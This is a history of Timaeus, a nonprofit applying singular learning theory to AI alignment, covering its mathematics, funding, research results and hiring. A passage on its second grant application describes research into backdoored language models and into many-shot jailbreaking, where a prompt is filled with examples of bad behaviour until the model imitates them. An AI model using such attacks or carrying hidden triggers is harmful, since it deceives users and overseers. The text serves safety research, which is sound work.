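# Timaeus: how independent alignment research became an organization

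## From independent study to a team with a research agenda, 2022 to mid-2023

Timaeus was a nonprofit research organization that applied singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of mathematical statistics, to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It began as a six-month project that four researchers proposed in the summer of 2023. By October the project had become a named organization, and in 2026 it merged into a new nonprofit, Resolution.

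Timaeus emerged at a time when small personal grants funded much independent research on AI safety. The payout report *April 2023* from the charitable Long-Term Future Fund (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) records 327 grants worth about $12 million between January 2022 and April 2023. Many were stipends that let one person study AI safety, or try out a research idea, for a few months.

### The four founders

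Jesse Hoogland came from physics. By the time he finished a master's degree in Amsterdam in 2021, he had written student theses on the statistical mechanics of learning machines. He then spent a year on a health-technology startup but realized he did not care about it, he told the physicist Hsu, host of the podcast Manifold. He had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015 and thought the danger was important but distant. The first AI coding assistants made it seem closer, so he joined MATS, a mentorship program that pairs new AI safety researchers with established ones. He was in its third cohort, in the winter of 2022, and stayed for the extension, working under the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger throughout. He also worked as a research assistant in David Krueger's AI safety lab at Cambridge.

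At MATS, Hoogland had a mentor and shared a cold, drafty office with Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to found Apollo Research, another AI safety organization. Hoogland says he then chose to work on SLT because one of his future co-founders introduced him to it and he saw that its mathematics was that of statistical physics, which he knew and most people in the field did not.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was a mathematician working on a doctorate, and Stan van Wingerden had been the chief technology officer of a trading firm. The senior member was Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne. He had spent decades on pure mathematics before two results persuaded him that deep learning had real scientific content: AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, and an early paper on scaling laws, which describe how neural networks improve regularly with more data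 and size. Looking for a way into the field, he opened a textbook by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe, the founder of SLT. He decided it could not possibly be true and put it away, but later came back to it.

### Singular learning theory

A neural network computes a function that depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training looks for a setting of the parameters with a low loss, which is the average error on the data. Classical statistics assumes that two different settings always give two different functions. Under that assumption, as data accumulate, the Bayesian posterior (the probability of each setting given the data so far) becomes bell-shaped around the best setting and gets narrower.

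Neural networks violate the assumption. In a common type of network, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the output unchanged. This redundancy is present everywhere in the network, so it does not distinguish one solution from another, but other redundancies do. For example, if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output, so a solution with many such units leaves many more weights free to vary than a solution with none. Watanabe worked out how Bayesian learning behaves in such models, which he called singular.

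His theory measures the slack with a number called the learning coefficient, written λ. Murfet gave a simple example in Filan (2024), *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Suppose that near some solution the loss looks like a sum of squares of the parameters. If there are ten parameters and all ten appear in the sum, any movement raises the loss, and λ is 10/2, or 5. If only eight appear, the other two can vary freely, and λ is 4. In general, λ describes how fast the set of nearby parameter settings shrinks as the allowed loss approaches the solution's own, and it need not be half a whole number. A low λ means a simple solution, with many nearby settings that have almost the same loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is λ at one particular solution, such as a trained network, and researchers estimate it from how quickly the loss rises around that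 point. The LLC later became the group's main tool. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, used refined versions to follow individual components of a small language model through training.

Watanabe's central result, the free energy formula, puts the loss and λ together. For the region of parameter space around a given solution, and keeping only the two leading terms,

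F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of data samples, L the loss of the solution and λ its learning coefficient. The free energy F is the negative logarithm of the total posterior weight in the region, so the solution with the lower F gets the larger share of the probability. The first term is a charge for fitting badly and grows in proportion to the data. The second is a charge for complexity and grows only with the logarithm. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, the introduction to SLT that Hoogland wrote at MATS, points out that for a classical model with d parameters λ is simply d/2, and the formula turns into the Bayesian information criterion that statisticians have long used to choose between models.

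Suppose solution A is simple, with λ = 10, and solution B is more complex, with λ = 30, but B's loss is lower by 0.01. B's advantage in fit is then 0.01n, and its extra penalty for complexity is 20 ln n.

| Samples n | B's gain in fit, 0.01n | B's extra complexity charge, 20 ln n | Lower F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 138 | A |
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | A |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | about equal |
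| 100,000 | 1,000 | 230 | B |

The posterior favors A until n reaches about 19,800, and then favors B, the more accurate solution. The change is abrupt because the odds between the two depend exponentially on the difference in F. The odds are roughly 150 to 1 for A at about 19,200 samples, and roughly 150 to 1 for B at about 20,300. The posterior jumps from one region of parameter space to another, whereas in a classical model it would have moved smoothly toward its target. SLT calls this jump a phase transition, by analogy with freezing or boiling.

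The formula is exact only in the limit of very large n, though. The example leaves out smaller terms, and Murfet told Filan that the constant term is not negligible at the sample sizes of the group's own experiments. A transition that the two leading terms predict might in practice come early, late or not at all.

### From the theory to a plan for alignment

The four eventually published a research agenda called developmental interpretability. It was based on the idea that if a network learns by jumping between qualitatively different solutions, its internal structure develops in stages, and researchers could hope to detect each piece as it forms. The name comes from developmental biology, which explains an adult organism by the steps through which it developed from an embryo.

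The formula describes Bayesian learning, but neural networks are trained differently. The n in the formula counts the samples seen by a Bayesian learner, which considers every parameter setting at once. A real network has one setting at a time, which stochastic gradient descent adjusts step by step to reduce the error. Murfet told Filan that applying the prediction to real training had no rigorous justification, but that one could guess the two processes were similar and then check. Hoogland had named the same gap in his MATS introduction as his biggest source of doubt about the theory. The founders knew about this problem, the weakest part of their plan, before they asked anyone for money.

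Hoogland told Hsu that alignment researchers should care which solution a network settles into because many different ways of learning from the data produce the same behavior in training, and nobody can guarantee that they will still behave the same way on data the system has not seen. The group later sharpened this point in *You Are What You Eat* (2025), which argues that most current alignment techniques shape the training data and so affect the network's internal structure only indirectly. On that view, researchers badly need a theory of which structures a given body of data will produce. In 2023 the group still focused on the transitions themselves, as the moments when a dangerous capability or a bad value might appear and when someone could intervene or stop the training run.

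Watanabe developed the theory. Murfet first proposed applying it to alignment, in a plan that grew out of metauni, an online learning community he had founded, where he and others ran seminars. Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel brought it to alignment researchers. The team described this division of credit in its funding application on Manifund, a platform that publishes grant proposals.

Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to Murfet out of the blue to ask how SLT might bear on alignment. Murfet, who does not get to all his email, left the first message unanswered. When Gietelink Oldenziel wrote again, Murfet replied that he did not think the theory was useful for alignment. He told Filan that he changed his mind partly because of further reading and partly because of an uncomfortable thought about his profession. He did mathematics to bring forward discoveries that might otherwise take decades, and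 that reason looked much weaker if machines were soon going to make such discoveries for a few cents of electricity. He had already been moving toward the study of learning machines, so turning to alignment was not a large step. But without Gietelink Oldenziel's persistence, he might not have taken it in time to matter for Timaeus.

Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel meanwhile wrote a sequence of posts on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety field discusses its work. *Singular Learning Theory*, the forum's page on the subject, lists Hoogland's introduction alongside an interview with Murfet and several shorter pieces on loss landscapes and the state of deep learning theory. The introduction is chatty and rather provocative (Hoogland tells readers that statistical learning theory is lying to them), but it carries the derivation through to the free energy formula and ends with a long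 list of objections. Its acknowledgments show that the future team was already working together months before it had a name or a budget. Murfet and Gietelink Oldenziel had commented on the draft, and Hoogland says he is deeply indebted to the metauni seminars and to the master's thesis of Liam Carroll, a student at Melbourne.

Filan, an outsider to the project, remembers meeting Hoogland at an effective altruism conference, hearing about a weird math theory, and telling him to follow his dreams. At some point in 2023, Filan recalls, the theory seemed to be all anyone was talking about.

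### The summit and the July agenda

On April 1, 2023, the organizers announced a two-week meeting in Berkeley called *Singularities against the singularity*. The first week, starting June 19, was a course for anyone with roughly an undergraduate degree in mathematics, physics or computer science, with lectures on thermodynamics, algebraic geometry and SLT, and introductions to alignment. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) invited the public to watch a free live stream of the course from the Topos Institute, a mathematics research institute. The second week was held in person at the Rose Garden Inn and focused on one worked example, a published study of very small networks that store more features than they have room for. The program also included a hackathon for building tools based on SLT.

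About 140 people took part online and 40 in person, according to the team's application on Manifund, and the organizers recorded more than 30 hours of lectures. Joar Skalse attended, and in November he published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023), in which he denied that SLT explains why neural networks generalize, the claim made in the title of Hoogland's introduction. Skalse had by then spent days on the material, and few research programs without a budget get that much attention from their critics.

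Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) published the agenda, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, on July 12, ten days after the summit closed. Their working hypothesis was that enough of what a network learns arrives in phase transitions for these to be a sensible way to organize the study of networks, though they did not claim that all of it does. As motivating examples, they used the small networks from the summit's second week and the "induction heads" that help language models continue a repeated pattern, both from earlier work by others. They conjectured that most of the sudden changes people had reported during training were transitions in SLT's strict sense, but said they had checked the connection by hand only in the small networks. They also listed ways the whole idea could fail. The post ended with a first phase of work, to be measured in papers, after which they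 expected to know within about six months whether the agenda was viable.

### Who paid

The funding for this period can be only partly traced. The organizers' announcement and Lin's invitation mention no funder for the summit, but registration was free, so someone other than the participants presumably covered at least some of the costs. Bergal and colleagues list neither the summit nor any of the four founders among the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees. The fund may still have supported them, since the report stops at the end of April 2023 and 52 grantees had asked to be left out.

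The funding behind Hoogland's apprenticeship in MATS is easier to trace. The Long-Term Future Fund gave the program $316,000 in June 2022. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, supported the third cohort and then gave a further $245,000 for its extension in London. These grants went to the program as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence of what Hoogland lived on, while Murfet had his university post.

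In February 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund paid Carroll $8,000 for six weeks of work turning his thesis into a series of posts explaining the theory to computer scientists. Carroll says in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)* that he timed the posts to coincide with the summit.

It was a bad time to look for more funding. By early July the Long-Term Future Fund had less than $1 million in reserve and had put on hold about 40% of the grants it would otherwise have made. The four founders had a following, a public plan, and a professional mathematician who had published dozens of papers in neighboring fields, but they had no research money. In their Manifund application that summer, they wrote that they had secured no other funding and had sent similar, broader requests to Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Their first grant came through Manifund, and the team put it at $142,000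 when it announced Timaeus that October.

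## Two public grant applications and what came of them

In the summer of 2023, the four founders posted an application on Manifund for six months of funding to find out whether developmental interpretability was viable. They proposed to finish analyzing phase transitions in the very small networks from the summit, do the same for induction heads, and then look for transitions in a range of models whose internal structure researchers already partly understood. In those models, they would separate the weights that drive each transition from those that respond to it, and compare their findings with the structures present at the end of training. They also planned a fellowship to assess confidentially whether the work might speed up AI capabilities. The founders, who would judge the results themselves, wrote in one place that they would learn whether the agenda was viable and in another that they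 expected to confirm that it was.

### Four backers and one expert

The money came through regranting. A donor gives to Manifund, a US charity, which divides the money into budgets for individual experts called regrantors. Each regrantor picks projects without a committee and publishes the amount of each grant and the reasons for it. Manifund checks each grant before paying it and can veto it, but strongly defers to the regrantor. At the fastest, the money reaches the recipient's bank account within a week of the recommendation.

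*What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson's review of past grants for Manifund, counts $143,200 from four regrantors: Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Kidd gave $20,000 and Abramovitch $10,000, so Hubinger and Weinberg together gave $113,200. Small donors brought the total to $144,650, which Timaeus later called its "initial budget of $145k". The $112,000 figure that also circulates is an early count from when Kidd was just joining the program. In the October announcement, the team put the regrantors' total slightly low, at $142,000.

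Weinberg, who helped build Manifund, first considered a dominance assurance contract, in which backers collect a bonus if a project misses its funding goal. She instead offered to add 10% to what other regrantors gave, and Hubinger accepted. If the match covered his whole gift, he gave about $103,000 and she about $10,000.

Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS, and Richardson considers this the ideal use of regranting, because the donors benefited from what Hubinger privately knew about an applicant they had never heard of. Hubinger did not readily fund independent researchers in general. Explaining a different grant on Manifund, he wrote that independent alignment work without mentorship did not have a fantastic track record, but he had mentored Hoogland himself.

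According to Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting*, the other backers, Weinberg and Kidd, contributed because of Hubinger's gift and endorsement. Kidd, who co-directs MATS and so also knew Hoogland from there, had read several of the team's posts and watched several talks, but still felt he did not fully understand the research. The people impressed him, though, and he wanted to act quickly because Hoogland and Murfet had told him they needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant, and larger funders seemed slower. He chose $20,000 because Hoogland estimated that a paper needed $40,000, roughly the cost of a research assistant for a year, and he invited someone else to fund the other half.

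Abramovitch, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, wrote that he was not equipped to judge SLT. He also thought the team had not worked out what it would do if it succeeded. He funded the project anyway, because the researchers cost little to fund, because he wanted Murfet in the field, and because the project might grow into an organization. He disclosed that he might want to hire van Wingerden as a consultant, which the grant made less likely.

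The four public names therefore amount to rather less than four independent assessments of the mathematics. The program was meant to work this way. Manifund encourages regrantors to fund people in their own networks whom bigger funders have not noticed, and gives Hubinger's grants to his own mentees as an example. But an equally good applicant who had never met a regrantor would have had a harder time getting funded. Weinberg acknowledged this when she wrote that much of the dissatisfaction with funding came from how hard it was for people without Bay Area connections.

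Hoogland told Richardson that the grant let the team start months earlier. Because the grant was public, other funders could see who was backing the work and why. Hoogland was "pretty sure" that this played a significant role in later grants, including the one from SFF. Manifund makes the same point when it raises money for regranting, so both have an interest in the claim. Richardson thinks the team would probably have found other funding anyway.

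### What the six months produced

Timaeus reported in February 2024 that it was substantially more confident in the agenda. Hoogland called the project a major success when closing the grant on Manifund, and wrote that the main predictions of SLT and developmental interpretability had held up in several settings. Most of the evidence came from three results.

The first concerned the method for estimating the LLC. The team's collaborators had shown that they could estimate it accurately in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. A deep linear network is a stack of layers with nothing nonlinear between them, so it can only compute linear functions. That makes it unsuitable as a language model, but mathematicians can calculate its LLC exactly, which lets researchers check the estimates.

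The second result came from the small networks of the summit. Chen and colleagues analyzed the possible solutions and the transitions between them in detail in a special case, and the LLC detected the transitions. The third came from two somewhat more realistic models, a language model with 3 million parameters and a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) with 50,000 parameters that learned to solve regression problems. In these models, the team found developmental stages that were hard to see in the loss but showed up in the LLC.

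This was a good return on about $145,000, though the grant didn't fund all of the work, since the team had mostly or entirely finished two of the papers before the October launch. The models studied were also very different from the systems that worry alignment researchers. The 100-million-parameter figure applies only to the linear networks, and the team still hoped to analyze GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by the end of the year.

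Two promised items were missing. Hoogland wrote that sorting weights into drivers and responders was still to be done, in the next few months. He did not mention the assessment of capability risk, but it was supposed to be confidential, so the team may have done it without saying so.

### Stages or phase transitions?

The October launch post had acknowledged that nobody knew how common phase transitions were in training. A commenter on the post asked whether anyone had established that they occur at all outside toy networks. Many networks show an S-shaped loss curve, in which the loss stays flat, drops quickly and then levels off. But in physics, a phase transition requires that a different state come to minimize some energy, and an S-shaped curve can arise without that change. For example, a skill might need two components that are useless on their own. While each is weak, improving the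 other barely helps, so learning is slow. As both improve, each makes the other more useful, and learning speeds up until there is little left to gain. The commenter suspected that induction heads form in this way.

Murfet replied that people were using the term for two different events. In a dynamical transition, the training process moves from the neighborhood of one solution to the neighborhood of another. In a Bayesian transition, the posterior jumps between solutions as the free energy formula predicts. One can then ask whether a given dynamical transition has an underlying Bayesian one. He wrote that, with enough data, the only real requirement is that the later solution have the higher LLC, like solution B in the earlier example. If the later solution had both a lower loss and a lower LLC, the posterior would prefer it at every n and would never switch.

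This gave the team something to measure, though Murfet admitted that it had not yet been established for realistic networks. By February Timaeus had started calling the transitions it had found in the two transformers "developmental stages", following developmental biologists. It explained that the transitions were consistent with Bayesian ones but not necessarily fast when counted in training steps.

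The new term is more accurate, but part of the safety case for studying transitions is weaker if the stages are slow. The argument was that a model changes gradually between transitions, so an observer can see where it is heading, but extrapolation fails at a transition. Studying slow stages could still catch changes that don't show up in the loss, which is useful for interpretability.

Some of the stages also fit Murfet's criterion badly. Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, the team's second application on Manifund, describes stages in which the loss changes only slightly while the LLC falls substantially. A simpler solution that fits about as well should be favored from the start, at least on the formula's two leading terms. The LLC detects something real in these stages, but the simple account in which greater accuracy gradually comes to outweigh greater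 complexity does not explain it.

Skalse's objection that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalize would hold even if every stage were a textbook transition. A preference for solutions with a low λ explains good performance on new data only if the functions needed for real problems have a low λ in neural networks. Whether they do depends on the architecture and does not follow from the general theory. Readers sympathetic to the agenda replied, in effect, that this piece and a proper link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent were both missing but might be found. Timaeus listed Skalse's post as of interest in its February update, pointed to the extensive discussion beneath it, and continued its measurement work.

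The best evidence from the measurements bears on both sides of the argument. Carroll and colleagues, whose results Timaeus summarized in early 2025, trained transformers on regression problems where the network must infer a rule from a few examples. The network memorized the problems when the training data contained few distinct ones, and learned ridge regression, a general method that also works on unfamiliar problems, when it contained many. In between, it learned the general method first and later abandoned it for memorization. As measured by the LLC, the memorizing solution became more complex as the number of problems grew, until it was too complex for the network to learn.

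This is very close to the trade-off in the free energy formula, and it appeared in ordinary training, where the founders had only been able to guess that the formula would apply. SLT successfully explained which solution the network ended up with, but in the intermediate case that was the memorizing solution, which was worse for new problems.

### The second application

In 2024 the team applied to Manifund again, asking for $670,000 to spend over eight months. It had enough money to operate for six months and wanted to extend that to about a year. It also wanted to apply the LLC to practical safety problems, and it proposed four projects.

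One project started from a finding by Hubinger and colleagues about backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off. They had trained a backdoor into a language model and then tried to remove it with further training, which instead taught the model a more specific backdoor. They suspected that training tends to produce the simpler modification, and Timaeus thought it could make this idea precise with the free energy formula. Another project would detect backdoors by measuring the LLC on slightly different sets of inputs, on the theory that a compromised model might process some of them differently. The next would study many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of bad behavior until the model produces it too. The last was an "understanding-based" evaluation, which would test how a model arrives at its behavior as well as the behavior itself.

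More than half of the budget, $355,000, was for researchers and research assistants, the equivalent of 3.4 full-time people. Another $145,000 was for the core team and support staff, $55,000 for computing, and $30,000 for travel and retreats. The remaining $85,000 was for a buffer and the costs of a fiscal sponsor, the legal entity that received and administered the team's money.

The second application raised $80,680, which was 12% of the request and slightly less than one month of planned spending. None of the donors explained why it did so much worse than the first. By then the team had secured $800,000 from several funders, which is probably part of the reason, since regrantors preferred projects that nobody else had found. After hearing of the SFF grant, Abramovitch had already written that he would not consider funding Timaeus for the time being.

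Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organization FAR AI, supported the application. He wrote that Timaeus had quickly assembled a strong team with substantial output, and deserved some credit for popularizing the study of networks throughout training. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, another research group, had begun its own work in that style. But Gleave had not evaluated the research in depth, did not understand SLT well enough to judge whether the approach was tractable, and asked others not to defer to him. He had seen elegant theories of deep learning disappoint before. The neural tangent kernel, for example, is an approximation that makes very wide networks mathematically manageable, but he thought it had not explained much about real ones. If SLT also turned out to be a dead end, he expected the team to notice and move on.

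He also declared two conflicts of interest. He advised Timaeus informally about once a month, and Hoogland worked from FAR AI's co-working space, which might earn a little if Timaeus grew. Austin Chen approved the grant on Manifund's behalf and replied that such conflicts were acceptable as long as regrantors and donors disclosed them.

Kidd, Abramovitch and Gleave were all willing to pay for the team even though they were unsure about the theory. That is a defensible way to fund early research, but it makes the grants poor evidence that SLT is right.

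### Larger models, and four projects that changed shape

The new projects depended on estimating the LLC in much larger models. The method starts from a trained network and samples nearby parameters, using a version of the training algorithm with added noise and a pull back toward the starting point. The average rise in loss, multiplied by n/ln n, gives the estimate of λ. Timaeus found that a few hundred samples, spread over a handful of runs, often gave consistent measurements even in large models, although in principle a model with more parameters might need prohibitively many. Sampling took more memory than training, but the standard ways of splitting a model across machines kept the memory use manageable. The noise level and the strength of the pull were harder to choose, and the team made the results less sensitive to them by borrowing techniques from modern training algorithms.

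By early 2025 the estimates worked in models with billions of parameters, up from a 3-million-parameter language model a year earlier. Academic reviewers were also becoming more receptive. AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning, accepted the paper on the estimator, and ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, made the one on attention heads a spotlight paper. Timaeus cautioned that its results did not yet show that the techniques would scale to frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters or make AI safer.

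The applications went less smoothly. Hoogland wrote in early 2025 that the team had gone straight to the evaluation project because the proposal was not fully funded and other research had opened up new possibilities. He promised a final update in April, but it came in August 2026, with an apology, more than a year after the funded work had stopped. Lack of money cannot fully explain what he reported, since other grants had covered the rest of the runway, and he also cited changing priorities.

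The evaluation project became "singular psychometrics", a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute. The team wanted to know whether the LLC could distinguish a model that had memorized a benchmark from one that had learned the underlying skill. In early 2025 the team expected to finish by the end of March, but it never published the work. Other researchers had independently taken up some of the project's key ideas, which made it less valuable. Some of the remaining work went into *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which uses SLT to connect a network's complexity with its compressibility. The institute funded that paper, and the topic is relevant to security because a model that compresses well is easier to steal.

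Timaeus did not do the jailbreaking project, although it studied related questions in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026). The conceptual half of the work on simplicity and deception became the position paper *You Are What You Eat*, and the applied half continued in *Patterning* (2026), accepted at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. Patterning tries to choose training data that will produce a desired structure in a model, the reverse of interpretability, which reads the structure that training has produced. The team used it to target biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training.

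Timaeus never built the backdoor detector. It reported that someone outside the team had independently proposed and completed a similar project using the Bayesian influence function, with good results. That function is closely related to the LLC measurements Timaeus had planned to use.

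## Hiring, pay and further funding, 2023 to early 2026

In August 2023, as the first money came in from Manifund, the founders advertised for research assistants. They had set aside $70,000, nearly half of their budget of about $145,000, for one to four people. Base pay was $35,000 a year, and the assistants would work as contractors at $17.50 an hour until at least March 2024. At that rate, four full-time assistants would use up the $70,000 in half a year. In *Open Call for Research Assistants in Developmental Interpretability* (2023), the team asked mainly for people who could write software and run machine learning experiments. It leaned toward skilled experimentalists who knew no SLT over less experienced programmers who knew some.

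### The first research assistants

Several readers thought the pay was too low. One put it at roughly 76% below the minimum for a machine learning engineer at Google and said they would apply at about $50 an hour. Another replied that the real gap was wider, because Google also pays in shares, bonuses and benefits. A third suggested hiring fewer people and paying them more, which would also leave the founders with fewer people to manage.

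Hoogland answered that academia was the better comparison. Research assistants and doctoral students often earned about $35,000, and the team would offer mentorship and training as universities do. He added that people had to be "somewhat crazy" to go into research, and that the founders were paying themselves even less. He expected most of the hires to live outside the United States, where the money would go further, and a reader in Thailand agreed that the budget was good for hiring in Asia.

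The best objection to the comparison came from a doctoral student on about $40,000 a year. The student put up with low pay largely because it led to a degree that employers everywhere recognize, from a well-known university, and Timaeus could provide neither the degree nor the reputation. It could offer its assistants a place on research papers, but in 2023 its name meant little outside a small part of the AI safety field.

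Hoogland had also predicted that enough strong candidates would take the pay cut. Seventy people applied and the team invited ten to interview, though it is unknown how many others saw the rate and didn't apply. The team turned down a fair number of decent candidates because they wanted part-time work, even though it had encouraged talented part-timers to apply. It told applicants that more than half of them could have improved their applications by tidying their public code or making a personal website. It also admitted that it had almost certainly made mistakes in choosing.

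Timaeus named its first two assistants, Sai Niranjan and George Wang, when it announced itself in October. By February 2024 it had six people and had come to agree with part of the critics' view. It wrote that it paid well below the standard rates in AI safety research and would lose excellent researchers in the long run as a result. It also wanted more computing power and, above all, senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects.

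### A fiscal sponsor and larger grants

Timaeus began under a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, a US public charity that serves AI safety projects. Ashgro handles accounting, grants, expenses and human resources for its projects, which can accept money from nearly any source because Ashgro is a charity. The founders could therefore take institutional grants and pay people without first setting up their own charity.

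The first large grant came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in late 2023. In SFF's process, a handful of recommenders each estimate how valuable additional money would be to each applicant. An algorithm allocates money according to each recommender's estimates in turn, the recommenders discuss the result and revise their numbers, and the donors decide how much weight to give each recommender. SFF's list of grants (2023) shows $426,000 for Timaeus through this process and another $29,400 through Lightspeed Grants, which ran at the same time. The total of $455,400 came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Figures of about $500,000 for the grant are probably rounded up.

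SFF designed the process to favor applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are not, so the grant does not imply broad agreement about SLT. But it was three times the team's first budget and nearly covered the additional $500,000 that Timaeus had said in October it could use.

The same list includes $20,000 that SFF awarded, before the round was complete, to the organizers of the June summit in Berkeley. Carroll, the former Melbourne student who had written the introductory posts on SLT, received $50,900 from Lightspeed to work independently on developmental interpretability.

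Timaeus hoped to raise between $1 million and $5 million in the second quarter of 2024 if the research went well, but this took longer. By mid-2024, it had secured a total of $800,000 from Manifund, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), enough to last until January 1, 2025. Timaeus did not give separate amounts, but if the total includes the first Manifund grant, the Long-Term Future Fund and AISTOF together contributed about $200,000. Timaeus then received only a fraction of what it requested in its second Manifund application.

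The larger grants arrived just as that runway was ending. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants, totaling $1,557,000, that the foundation made in January 2025 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) gives different figures for Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, listing one grant of $2 million and one of $1.5 million, both in 2025.

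The two accounts are consistent if Manifund counted the two January grants as a single grant of $1.5 million and a separate $2 million followed later in the year. Open Philanthropy would then have committed about $3.56 million in 2025, though only Manifund's account supports the $2 million. In early 2025, Timaeus put its funding for the year at around $2.5 million, which is enough to include the $1,557,000 but not both of Manifund's figures, unless some of the money was for later years.

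Timaeus relied heavily on one donor at a time. Tallinn's $455,400 was 57% of the money it had raised by mid-2024, and the January grants were about 62% of its funding for 2025. SFF continued to support it, and the UK AI Security Institute became a funder as well as a research partner, which made Timaeus somewhat less dependent on any single donor.

### From hourly contracts to salaries, and partly back

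In July 2024, Timaeus looked for two more research assistants, starting at $35 an hour, double the previous year's rate. The contracts ran for only six months and carried no benefits. The team itself had only about six months of funding left, so it could hardly have offered better terms.

The January 2025 hiring round was the first to offer proper salaries. Timaeus wanted a research lead, two research scientists and an engineer, at $70,000 to $140,000 a year. Staff would get five weeks of vacation, health cover or its cash equivalent, and unlimited sick leave. The organization planned to open an office in Berkeley or London within six months and to sponsor visas. It had eight people and expected to grow to as many as twelve. The $2.5 million budget, divided among twelve people, was about $208,000 each, which had to cover computing, travel and administration as well as pay.

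In May, the team advertised for someone to take over its administration. Timaeus' *Director of Operations* (2025) gives the salary as $135,000, while a version on a job board listed up to $162,000. In August, Timaeus (2025) sought another engineer at the same salary range as in January. By then it had hubs in Berkeley, London and Melbourne.

Timaeus went back to hourly contracts for engineers and scientists in January 2026, at $50 to $100 an hour. Its list of openings dates this round to January 7, and applications closed on January 24. In April, Timaeus held its last hiring round before the merger and let candidates choose between employment and a contract (Timaeus, 2026).

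| Date | Role | Pay | Type of contract | Selection after the application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug. 2023 | 1–4 research assistants | $17.50 an hour | Contractor, to March 2024 at minimum | Interview |
| July 2024 | 2 research assistants | From $35 an hour | Contractor, 6 months | Background interview and coding interview, 30 minutes each |
| Jan. 2025 | Research lead, 2 scientists, engineer | $70,000–140,000 a year | Full-time, with benefits | One or two paid 4-hour tests, call, technical interview, references |
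| May 2025 | Director of operations | $135,000–162,000 a year | Full-time, with benefits | Paid test, two interviews, references |
| Aug. 2025 | Engineer | $70,000–140,000 a year | Full-time, with benefits | Paid 4-hour test, call, technical interview, references |
| Jan. 2026 | Engineers and scientists | $50–100 an hour | Contractor, 6–12 months | Paid 4-hour test, call, technical interview, references |
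| Apr. 2026 | 3 scientists, engineer, possibly a research lead | $80,000–200,000 a year | Employee or contractor | Call, optional coding test, paid work test, interview, references |

When Timaeus returned to contracts in January 2026, it started from salaries of $80,000 to $160,000, higher than those of the previous August, and added about 30% because contractors would get no health insurance or paid leave. That comes to $50 to $100 an hour over a working year of 2,080 hours. But the jobs were less secure. Although Timaeus had launched more than two years earlier and raised millions of dollars, it tied these jobs to particular grants lasting between six months and a year, and would not promise anything longer until it had confirmed further funding.

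Pay nevertheless rose a great deal. The lowest rate in January 2026 was the $50 an hour that the reader had asked for in 2023. The top of the 2025 salary range was only slightly above $133,000, which another reader had given as Google's minimum base salary for a machine learning engineer, so Timaeus still paid much less than industry. The $200,000 maximum in April included a 25% bonus for people who worked from one of the three hubs. It is hard to tell whether these increases brought pay up to the norm in AI safety, because salaries elsewhere in the field were also rising.

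Timaeus also improved its selection process. In 2023 the team judged most applicants on a form and whatever code it could find online, which favored people who were good at presenting their work. Timaeus introduced a paid test of about four hours on realistic tasks only once it had the larger grants. The test costs more but gives unknown candidates a fairer chance.

### Collaborators who became colleagues

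Timaeus found some of its staff among the 13 outside collaborators it named in October 2023. Zach Furman, an independent researcher, was a Timaeus research assistant by February 2024. Two others, Carroll and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, who worked in Krueger's lab at Cambridge, had positions with Timaeus by mid-2024. Carroll split his time between Timaeus and Gradient Institute, an Australian research nonprofit. His post there was jointly funded by Timaeus, according to the institute's *Liam Carroll*. A fourth collaborator, the Amsterdam mathematician Simon Pepin Lehalleur, became the first-named author of *You Are What You Eat*.

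After the summit, the team held a four-day workshop in September with collaborators at the University of Amsterdam, a hackathon in Melbourne in October, and a seven-day conference in Oxford in November. Academics came to the conference from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. The organizers then held two days for senior researchers to introduce them to long-term open problems in one part of the agenda.

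It is hard to credit the meetings with particular recruits. The Oxford meeting came too late to have brought in the 13 collaborators of October. Carroll had already written his thesis under Murfet, and Hoogland had been an assistant in the same lab as Farrugia-Roberts. The Amsterdam workshop may have brought in Pepin Lehalleur, or he may have helped to organize it. The meetings probably gave people who knew the founders slightly, or only through their writing, a chance to work on a problem with them for a few days.

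Much of the collaboration between meetings took place on a Discord server, where the team expected its research assistants to discuss their work and where outsiders could join them. The team also released devinterp, an open-source Python package for estimating the LLC and applying the team's other techniques, with documentation and introductory notebooks. Newcomers could use it to measure a network without writing the sampling code themselves, then show the result to the people who had invented the method. This was a good way for someone hoping to be hired to produce the visible work that the team had found missing from so many applications.

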